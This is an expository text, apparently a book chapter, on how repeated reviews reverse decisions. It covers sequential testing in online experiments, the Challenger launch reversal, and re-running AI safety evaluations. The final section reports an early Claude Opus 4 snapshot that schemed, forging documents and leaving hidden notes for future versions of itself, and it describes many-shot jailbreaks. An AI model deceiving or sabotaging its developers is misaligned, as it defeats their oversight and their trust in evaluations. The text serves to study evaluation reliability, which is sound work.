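Optimizely changed the p-value so that customers could keep watching their experiments. Johari, who advised the company, and Pekelis and Walsh, who worked there, argued that customers are right to want results as soon as the data allow. Berman and colleagues give another reason to prefer this change to a stricter threshold, since customers who stopped at 90% confidence were already ignoring the platform's 95% standard.

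The method keeps a running score. Suppose a shop knows that 10% of its visitors buy something and wants to test whether a new page raises this to 12%.

1. The score starts at 1.
2. When a visitor buys, the shop multiplies the score by 0.12/0.10, or 1.2, because a purchase is 1.2 times as likely if the new page works.
3. When a visitor leaves without buying, the shop multiplies the score by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978.
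4. If the score reaches 20, the shop concludes that the page has an effect.

If the page has no effect, the average multiplier is 1, since 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.88/0.90 = 1. The score then behaves like the gambler's money in the previous section. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the shop checks it.

If the page does raise purchases to 12%, the score tends to grow. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the average number of observations needed:

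N ≈ ln(1/α) / g,

where α is the permitted false-positive rate and g is the average growth in the score's logarithm per observation. Here g is 0.0021, so the shop needs about 1,400 visitors.

This simple score works badly if the shop guesses the wrong effect. If the new page raises purchases only to 11%, the score needs about 55,000 visitors to reach 20, and below roughly 10.97% it tends to shrink. Johari and colleagues therefore calculate a score for every possible effect size and take a weighted average. An average of fair games is still fair, so the threshold of 20 remains valid. The averaged score will also eventually reach 20 if the versions differ at all.

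The weights should resemble the effects that past experiments have found, but they need not be exact. In simulations, getting their spread wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and getting it wrong by a factor of 1,000 doubled the length. In a real A/B test the shop knows neither group's true rate, so Johari and colleagues use the observed difference between the groups and a normal approximation.

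The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest score so far. If the score has peaked at 8, the p-value is 0.125, and it stays there if the score falls. A customer can stop the experiment at any time and for any reason, and a useless variation still has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. Optimizely launched the method in January 2015.

### E-values and confidence sequences

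Statisticians now call a score of this kind an e-value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis, usually "no effect", is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, describes it as a gambler's winnings from betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. An e-process is a version that the analyst can update and check after each observation.

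*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that such a test is equivalent to Wald's sequential test without the lower threshold. A "no" is therefore never final, just as for the memoryless reviewer, yet the false-positive rate stays below 5% because the score carries earlier poor results forward. If the score has fallen to 0.1, it has to grow 200-fold to reach 20, and a useless variation has at most a 1 in 200 chance of doing that.

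The company loses this protection if it abandons a disappointing test and starts a new one with the score back at 1. Each new test of a useless page has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, so twelve independent tests of the same page have up to a 46% chance of producing at least one.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to the size of an effect. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the analyst calculates it once, at a time fixed in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) explains. A company can therefore stop when the interval excludes zero, or when it is narrow enough to show that any effect is too small to matter.

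### The price in sample size

A test that stays valid however often the experimenter looks requires stronger evidence at each look. With the averaged score, the test statistic z has to reach at least 3.04, compared with 1.96 for a single analysis at the 5% level. The corresponding confidence sequence is therefore at least 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary interval, and it needs at least 2.4 times as much data to be as narrow.

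Johari and colleagues used data from more than 40,000 past experiments to measure how many visitors their method needs in practice. For each experiment, they compared their method with a fixed-size test designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect the experiment had found. Their method sometimes finished sooner, but it could need two to three times as many visitors.

That comparison favours the fixed-size test, because it assumes the company knew the effect in advance. When Johari and colleagues assumed the company's guess was off by 30% or 50%, their method was typically much faster. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a company that guesses half the true effect plans for four times as many visitors as it needs. A company that guesses 50% too high plans for fewer than half the visitors it needs, and its chance of detecting the effect falls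 from 80% to about 50%.

A company that knows when it will check the results can run a smaller test than the always-valid method requires. The boundaries for a planned number of looks, described in the section on clinical trials, can add as little as a few percent to a trial's maximum size. The always-valid method is more useful when nobody knows in advance how often people will look or when the test will end. The distinction between the approaches may become less clear, since *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* shows that e-value tests are formally equivalent to methods that clinical trialists already use to change a trial's size midway.

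*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025), from Meta, reports that users of experimentation platforms increasingly improvise ways to make the most of limited resources, mainly by peeking at results. It proposes using predictive probabilities, which estimate from the data so far how an experiment is likely to turn out. A company that uses these estimates only to abandon unpromising tests doesn't need to correct for false positives, because stopping a test and rejecting the idea cannot produce one. The company may lose some good ideas, but it frees visitors for other experiments.

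### When the guarantee fails

The calculation in *Always Valid Inference* assumes that observations are independent and that behaviour doesn't change during the test. If the software counts each person's four visits as four people, and each person does the same thing every time, the z statistic comes out twice as large as it should. A threshold of 3.04 then acts as one of 1.52. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* offers methods that treat related records as a single cluster.

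Changes in customers' behaviour over time are harder to correct for. Regular customers might click on a new layout in its first week out of curiosity and then lose interest. The score may correctly reflect this early effect and lead the company to launch a page with no lasting benefit. A quarter of the experiments in Berman and colleagues' data ended within eight days, which leaves little time for novelty to wear off. A minimum running time would help, whichever p-value the company uses.

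The null hypothesis can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the new design. In the shop example, suppose that 11% of visitors were already buying from the old page, not 10%. A new page that made no difference would then also sell to 11%, but its score would still grow, typically reaching 20 after about 55,000 visitors. Comparing two random groups at the same time avoids this mistake. But if the software misses some purchases on one version, the recorded rates will differ, and a test that eventually detects any difference will detect this one.

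The always-valid p-value also covers only one way of searching for a good result. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a paper on AI systems that analyse product experiments, lists others: choosing the metric or group of users after seeing the results, and switching between statistical methods. The firms Miller and Hosanagar studied could see eight metrics on their dashboard. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, a firm that would launch on an improvement in any of them should require a score of 160 on one metric, rather than 20.

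### Requiring significance at several looks

*Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, a 2024 paper from Yahoo, offers a remedy that makes no assumptions about how the results of successive looks are related. The company declares an effect only if the result is significant at several looks. Suppose it plans d looks, requires significance at r of them, and each has a probability δ of being falsely significant. The overall false-positive rate is then at most

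dδ/r.

With d looks, each tested at level δ, the average number of falsely significant looks is dδ. A mistaken declaration requires at least r of them, so its probability is at most dδ/r. If the company requires three significant looks out of six, it can test each look at the 2.5% level and keep the overall error rate at or below 5%. If one significant look were enough, the same reasoning would require a level of 0.83%.

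The rule differs from waiting for two passes in a row, which only delays a mistake, as explained in the section on drug testing. The company fixes the number of looks and sets the significance level to match, so it can't wait for a lucky streak. A companion paper, *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (2024), gives plans for tests of fixed length.

In a test with no planned end, the significance level must eventually become stricter, but it can tighten more slowly if the required number of significant looks grows with the total number of looks. For example, if the company requires significance at half of all looks so far, it can validly set the level at 2.5% for the first look, 1.25% for the second, 0.63% for the third and fourth, and 0.31% for the next four. Other plans spread the allowance over thousands of looks. Their thresholds for z fall to about 2.6 before rising again, while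 the always-valid method's threshold never falls below 3.04.

Waiting for repeated significant results partly offsets the saving. If a test becomes significant and stays so, requiring significance at half of all looks doubles its length. Requiring it at only a fifth of looks limits the wait to a fifth of the total running time, and the thresholds are still generally lower than those of the always-valid method in the Yahoo comparison.

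The same rule would help the reviewer in the first section, who is considering a step worth −1 and has a 15.9% chance of mistakenly saying "yes" at each review. If the errors are independent and one "yes" in six reviews is enough, the chance of wrongly going ahead is 65%. If the reviewer completes all six reviews and requires three "yes" answers, that chance falls to 5.5%, while a step worth +1 is still approved 99% of the time. Shared errors would weaken this protection, but the chance of wrongly going ahead cannot exceed 6 × 15.9%/3, or 32%, however the errors are related.

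## The Challenger launch: a "no" reconsidered the same evening

Statisticians can calculate how often chance alone turns a "no" into a "yes" in drug tests, clinical trials and online experiments, but it is harder to tell whether chance played a part when people change their minds in a meeting. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold forecast for the next morning. After breaking off for half an hour to reconsider, it advised NASA to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, took detailed testimony about both answers, so it is possible to check what changed between them.

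### Flights that returned with damaged seals

The company, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Ignition forced the metal parts of the joint apart, so the rings had to spring into a widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

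Before each flight, Thiokol and NASA held a flight readiness review, a series of meetings that rose from the contractor to NASA headquarters. The designers had expected hot gas would never touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches off a primary ring, and the review for the next flight did not consider the damage at any level. By March 1984 reviewers were accepting some erosion. They had calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory ring had held pressure with 0.095 inches missing.

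In January 1985, a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far, and its boosters came back with soot behind the primary rings of four joints. Thiokol told NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, that low temperature had made this more likely, but called the condition acceptable. An 18-page briefing at Marshall was reduced to a single chart at headquarters that did not mention temperature. That April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed, so only the secondary ring held back the gas.

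Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which required reviewers to address the problem before every flight. He then waived the constraint six times in a row. Challenger's launch had no recorded waiver because staff had wrongly marked the problem as closed five days earlier. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because earlier flights had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, since even if every flight had a 10% chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would all return safely 8% of the time.

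### From "no" to "yes"

NASA had called off the 27 January launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah. After a first call in the late afternoon, 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida took part in a telephone conference that began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time.

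Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, argued that the O-rings on the 53°F flight had let through much more soot than those on any other flight, and that colder O-rings would take even longer to seal. He could not quantify the danger when asked. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch until the O-rings had reached 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, would not recommend launching against the engineers' advice.

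Marshall's managers objected. Soot had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the damage. Mulloy thought that the data did not weaken the accepted case for flying, and that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He told the Presidential Commission that the existing rule set a minimum air temperature of 31°F. With a minimum of 53°F, the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

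Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. They stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Boisjoly recalled no one speaking in favour of launch. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, asked whether anyone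 disagreed, and nobody spoke.

### What changed between the two answers

The forecast, the flight record and the people were the same at 11 p.m. as at 10:30. Mason testified that one point had not come across clearly before the break: in a test, an O-ring had still sealed after Thiokol cut 0.125 inches out of it. But Thiokol had already cited this result in its case for a flight in 1983, and the test did not address the engineers' fear that a cold ring would seal too late. The managers also counted on the secondary ring to seal if the primary failed, but NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring in December 1982 because the joint's movement could leave it without contact.

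But the burden of proof had shifted. Contractors normally had to show that they were ready to fly, but Lund testified that on that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". They could not, since most joints had survived most flights. The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and did not blame the ice for the accident, but thought NASA had again seemed to want proof of danger.

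Reversing the burden of proof can reverse a decision without changing anyone's estimate. Suppose that a step's true value is −1 and that a reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1. Proof of safety means an estimate of at least 1.64, and proof of danger means an estimate of −1.64 or lower. A reviewer who requires proof of safety approves the step 0.4% of the time. A reviewer who approves it unless there is proof of danger does so 74% of the time. A reviewer who approves any estimate above zero, and makes a fresh estimate at each review, would need eight reviews to have about the same chance of approving it.

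The evening fits the model's asymmetry. Marshall's challenge reopened Thiokol's "no" within minutes, but the later "yes" was final, even though McDonald kept arguing for delay at Kennedy. NASA staff told him it was not his concern. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

Fresh random error does not explain the reversal well. The same people had judged the same evidence half an hour apart, and in the casino guessing competitions, guesses that one person made in one sitting were highly correlated. Thiokol's answer also moved toward what a major customer had just argued for. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to accommodate that customer. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and both he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering.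 But Lund also said that Marshall had never challenged the company in this way before, and that he noticed the reversed burden of proof only days later.

### Vaughan's account and the Commission's

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004), a sociologist, explains that she began studying the launch as a case of misconduct and came to see it as a mistake. Press reports had turned the Commission's findings into a story about managers who broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. The waivers that had looked like rule-breaking were signed records of an extra review, and the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for many other shuttle parts.

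Vaughan found a process she calls the normalization of deviance. When a flight returned with damaged rings, engineers and managers first treated the damage as a possible danger, then analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. The next successful flight became a precedent for accepting more damage. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had themselves recommended launching earlier flights. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan 1997) adds that some engineers favoured launching Challenger, that the Commission called only opponents to testify, and that all but two engineers thought Thiokol's analysis that evening was flawed. Managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F.

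Vaughan explains the years before the accident better than a story of reckless managers and ignored engineers. She rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because the engineers analysed the damage each time. This is fair, but the engineers' analysis had predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion before a ring lost 0.171 inches. Marshall blamed a weak leak test on that joint and kept flying. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too.

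The Commission's account is stronger than Vaughan's on what senior officials did not know. The Commission found that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that officials at that level were apparently unaware of this constraint. Vaughan writes, however, that NASA's managers obeyed every launch decision rule. The two accounts agree more about the evening itself. Vaughan agrees that schedule pressure affected everyone and that Marshall's angry challenges intimidated the engineers.

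In the model's terms, Vaughan's history mainly describes shared error. Reviewers relied on the secondary ring from flight to flight, so further reviews by the same people were unlikely to expose the mistake. Each flight was also a separate step with its own review, rather than one refused step that finally passed. The danger grew because reviewers used each "yes" as a reason for the next.

### The flights left off the chart

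Marshall's objection about the 75°F flight was persuasive because the managers compared only the seven flights with damaged rings, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these each had two damaged rings, and the others had one each, so temperature seemed to make no difference. According to *Case study*, a textbook section on the disaster, the engineers left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature.

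But most shuttles had flown in warm weather, so even a low rate of damage would produce several warm flights with damage. Comparing the rates in warm and cold weather requires counting every flight, including those without damage. The table counts them for the joints between segments, using data from Simonoff (1999), a set of teaching notes. It omits one flight whose boosters sank.

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
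|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

If temperature had no effect, the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 250 times. A change in the leak test complicates the comparison. From February 1984, NASA tested these joints at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after the change. But even among the 15 flights from then on, the four coldest would all be damaged by chance only about once in 90 times.

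Vaughan repeats the omission by describing 75°F as the warmest launch. It was only the warmest with damage in these joints, and five flights without such damage were warmer. Leaving out the flights without damage hid what the flights with damage had in common, whereas Barr discarded failures, which made bad batches look good.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed all 23 flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), a paper that University of Waterloo teaching notes use to warn against judging a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the chance p of damage to a ring depends on the temperature T through

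ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT,

and finds the values of a and b that best fit the flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the O-ring temperature at Challenger's launch. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

A rough reconstruction shows where the 13% comes from:

1. Fitted to the number of eroded or heat-damaged primary rings on each flight, the formula gives each ring a 96% chance of such damage at 31°F. This leaves out the two rings at 75°F, which let soot past but did not burn.
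2. Two of the seven rings with such damage also let hot gas past, or 29%.
3. The secondary ring then has about an 8.4% chance of failing, a figure that Jackson, in a student project, takes from the 1989 paper.
4. Multiplying these gives 2.3% for one joint. With six joints, the chance that at least one fails is 13%.

At 60°F, the first figure falls to 12% and the final one to 2%. The estimate for 31°F is much less certain, because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. To allow for this kind of uncertainty, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also calculated a distribution for the chance of catastrophe at 31°F, with a mean of at least 16%.

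This analysis looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Before the accident, temperature was one of several suspected causes, along with the putty, the leak test and stray lint. Vaughan reports that engineers regarded the cold spell of January 1985 as a freak event and saw no urgency in studying it. But Thiokol's engineers named temperature as the danger before the launch, so statisticians did not just pick it afterwards from a long list because it happened to fit.

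Hindsight can also mislead people into taking the accident as proof that the decision was wrong. With a 13% risk, the launch was likely to succeed, and reviewers might have cited a success as evidence that the seals worked at 31°F. The decision to launch would still have been wrong, because waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of the risk.

### Telling noise from pressure

A reversal is evidence of repetition error only if the second review could have gone either way. Some evidence suggests that Thiokol's could have. Hardy had said he would accept a refusal, and Vaughan found that during the break, people at Marshall and Kennedy expected the launch to be cancelled. Marshall's top decision-maker was already listing people to call. Inside Thiokol, the outcome seems less open. The managers had heard Marshall's objections, excluded the engineers from the final decision and asked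 for proof of failure that nobody could give. If the same managers had met five times that night under the same conditions, they might well have given the same answer each time.

One reversal cannot show whether pressure or noise caused it, but a set of repeated reviews can help. If two reviews of the same step differ only in their fresh noise, "no" followed by "yes" is as likely as "yes" followed by "no". For a step worth −1 with independent errors, each sequence has a 13% chance. The two sequences remain equally likely if the reviews share some of their error, because the shared error affects both reviews alike. Pressure to proceed makes changes from "no" to "yes" more common than the reverse.

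An institution can run this test only if it reviews some of its approvals again, as well as its refusals. In the fingerprint study described earlier, examiners likewise received both their earlier matches and non-matches. An institution that reopens only its refusals will see changes in only one direction, whatever their cause.

The distinction also affects the remedy, because averaging several reviews would not remove a pressure that every reviewer faces. A reviewer who was not responsible to the customer or for the schedule would help more. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

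## Re-running safety evaluations on an AI model

An AI developer can put the same question to a model a hundred times in a few minutes, whereas nobody could hold the Challenger meeting again to see whether Thiokol's managers would have answered differently. The developer can therefore measure how much chance affects a safety test, but can just as easily repeat a failed test until the model passes.

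A pre-release evaluation estimates how a model will behave once people use it. Developers ask the model for help with crimes and weapons and count its refusals. They also hide hostile instructions in the material it reads, and place it in invented situations where deceiving people would serve its goal. They publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers resistance to hidden instructions, help with influence campaigns and cooperation with misuse. In this section, one run of an evaluation is a review, and a pass that clears the model for release is a "go".

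### Where the error comes from

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The answer to the same question can therefore change from run to run, so each run adds fresh noise. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still alter the text. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent several small models 876 harmful requests, five times each, at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%.

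The choice of prompts can affect the measured failure rate much more than the temperature does. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater 2026), the small model Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.5% of the time at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1. The same model failed 19.5% of the time at temperature zero on a different set of prompts, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater 2026) used to compare models.

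The grader is usually another AI model, and it adds errors of both kinds. When Larsen's main grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5, it graded the two answers differently in 3.6% of pairs. Re-running the evaluation produces a new set of these random errors, but it doesn't change how strict the grader is. Of the answers that Claude 3.5 Haiku classed as partial or full help, a second grader classed 2,520 as refusals. The opposite happened only 203 times.

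Repeated evaluations can also share an error when they all put too little effort into prompting. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 gave harmful answers to 1.6% of openly harmful requests. On a separate test, in which the attacker first supplied a long fake conversation full of harmful answers, it complied about 25% of the time. A developer that tests only direct requests will miss this weakness, however many times it repeats the tests.

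A model changes during training, and developers test saved copies called snapshots. Anthropic found that some Opus 4 snapshots did better on tests of weapons knowledge and others on tests of hacking or autonomy. Repeated tests of one snapshot cannot show how far it differs from the released version.

### What repeated sampling finds

Larsen tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, and ran each prompt 20 times on each model at a range of temperatures. The grader labelled every answer a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Much of this variation was between refusal and partial help, and counting partial help as refusal lowers the average share of prompts with more than one label from 25% to 11%. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were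 the most stable.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict on 92.5% of prompts. Errors on individual prompts partly cancel in an overall score, but they cancel less when the score depends on few cases. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain on a user's behalf, reports three runs of the model Qwen3.5-9B. The model's main success rate was 30%, 30% and 29%. Its rate of obeying injected instructions, measured on fewer cases, was 57%, 46% and 47%. A developer that required this second rate to be below 50% would have rejected the model on the first run and accepted it on either of the others.

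People who misuse a model can repeat their requests too. In 454 of Larsen's 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. For half of these combinations, a user would need two attempts or fewer on average to get a fully compliant answer.

Broadwater ran about 90 prompts on four models, first three times each and then up to 100 times. With three answers per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can hide large differences in reliability.

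Repetition can't explain that whole gap, because more answers make an estimate more precise but don't raise the average failure rate. Broadwater's scoring scheme, applied to the 9,000 answers from each model, gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. A sample of 270 answers would very rarely score as high as 0.978 or 0.989, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in the grading. The failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Nearly four-fifths of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's avoided the request without clearly refusing it. If only harmful answers count, the rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS.

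Fewer prompts look perfectly safe when the model answers each one more times. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 2% of the time has a 94% chance of drawing none in three answers, but only a 13% chance in 100. As this arithmetic predicts, the share of prompts with no failures fell for all four of Broadwater's models as the number of answers increased.

### A model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time

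Suppose a developer wants to release a model only if fewer than 2% of its answers to some kind of request are harmful, and accepts a 5% risk of error. It draws 149 prompts at random and requires a clean answer to every one. A model with a true rate of 2% passes with probability

0.98^149 = 4.9%.

If the developer instead draws a new batch after each failure and releases the model after the first clean one, the chance of a mistaken release within ten batches is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^10, or 40%. Restarting the count at every harmful answer, rather than finishing the batch, fits more attempts into the same 1,490 answers and raises the chance of 149 clean answers in a row to 80%.

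The developer has a legitimate reason to retest, because a model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, well within the limit, fails the first batch 53% of the time. The solution is to count the earlier answers too. If the developer plans all 1,490 answers from the start and allows at most 20 harmful ones, the 2% model passes about 4% of the time and the 0.5% model almost always passes.

An always-valid score, like those in the section on online experiments, lets the developer stop earlier. To test a rate of 2% against one of 0.5%, the score starts at 1 and changes with each answer:

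1. A clean answer multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015.
2. A harmful answer multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, which divides it by four.
3. The developer may release the model when the score reaches 20.

Passing takes 198 answers if none are harmful, because ln 20 / ln(0.995/0.98) is 197.2. Each harmful answer adds about 91 more, which is ln 4 / ln(0.995/0.98). A model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 2% or higher has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, even if the developer never stops testing. A model with a 0.5% rate is certain to pass eventually and needs about 370 answers on average. A model with a 1.5% rate is also within the limit, but it will usually never pass because its score tends to shrink.

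### Asking the same questions again

These figures assume new prompts each time. New prompts take work to write, so a developer may reuse the old ones. The effect of reusing them depends on how the harmful answers are distributed across prompts. Each model in the table below gives harmful answers 2% of the time overall and has a 4.9% chance of passing the first batch. The last two columns give its chance of passing at least one of ten batches.

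| Where the harmful answers come from | Same 149 prompts each time | New prompts each time |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, 2% of the time | 40% | 40% |
| One prompt in 10, 20% of the time | 35% | 40% |
| One prompt in 25, half the time | 27% | 40% |
| One prompt in 50, every time | 4.9% | 40% |

When the developer reuses the prompts, all the error in the last row is shared. Larsen's models fall between the extremes because most prompts always got the same label, but a sizeable minority did not.

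Reusing prompts therefore makes a lucky pass less likely, but it can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the developer of the last row's model collects its 198 clean answers by asking 20 prompts ten times each. The chance that none of the 20 prompts is harmful is 0.98^20, or 67%, and in that case the score passes 20. The test's error rate is then 67% instead of the intended 5%. To prevent this, the developer has to count prompts rather than answers.

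Dependence between answers also affects error bars. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 98.43% of harmful requests harmlessly, with a margin of 0.30 percentage points. If that is a 95% margin, it corresponds to about 6,600 independent answers. Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts, but they covered several languages and two modes of the model. Closely related prompts would add less information than unrelated ones, just as repeat visits by one customer add less to an A/B test than visits by different customers.

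### Stopping when the estimate is precise

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) proposes a way to collect fewer repeated answers from a model. Pilditch works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. His software, optstop, calculates a Bayesian interval for the model's success rate as answers arrive, and stops once the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, the rule would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned answers. The resulting scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

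Stopping at a set precision leaves much less room for luck than stopping at a favourable verdict. But a lucky run can still end the test early, because intervals are narrower when the estimated rate is near zero. In a simplified version with a uniform prior, 68 clean answers in a row narrow a 97% interval to less than five percentage points, and the 2% model produces such a run 25% of the time. Pilditch anticipates this problem for dangerous skills that a model shows only rarely. If the measured rate is below 1%, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which would raise the requirement in the simplified version to 348 clean answers.

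Deciding to stop testing also has to be separate from deciding to pass the model. After 68 clean answers, the interval still runs from zero to almost 5%, so it doesn't rule out a rate of 2%. And in one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

### Any alarm or any pass

Repetition makes a test stricter if a single bad result blocks release. If the developer in the example ran ten batches and required all of them to be clean, the 2% model would have almost no chance of passing. But a model with a rate of only 0.1% would also fail 77% of the time.

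Anthropic counted results in this cautious direction when it tested Claude Opus 4 for dangerous capabilities. It tested several snapshots of the model, including some without safety training, which would not refuse the tests, and gave its decision-makers all their scores. The winner's curse applies to the highest of these scores, but here it leads to more protection. Anthropic applied its stricter set of safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them, although it had not established that the model did.

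The effect reverses if a developer tests several snapshots and releases whichever one passes. With ten snapshots that each give harmful answers 2% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is again 40%, even though each is tested on only one batch. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen snapshot once more on new prompts, where its chance of passing by luck is again 4.9%.

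A developer that runs many evaluations faces a similar temptation. If a safe model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It is reasonable for the developer to check an alarm, but if it re-runs only the tests that raised alarms and accepts the first pass, it makes the same mistake as a drug laboratory that looks for errors only after a failed test.

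### Claude Opus 4: a repair or a new draw?

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo's tests place a model in an invented company where it could deceive or sabotage its developers to achieve a goal, behaviour that researchers call scheming. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some runs it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future versions of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot publicly or within the company.

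Anthropic had observed similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the early snapshots being far too willing to follow harmful system prompts. A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before a conversation. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training, because it did not think the omission was the only cause. In one internal test, a system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

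When Anthropic published the system card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on its own similar scenarios and judged the model roughly in line with others already in use. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it a "strange choice" not to bring Apollo back for the final version.

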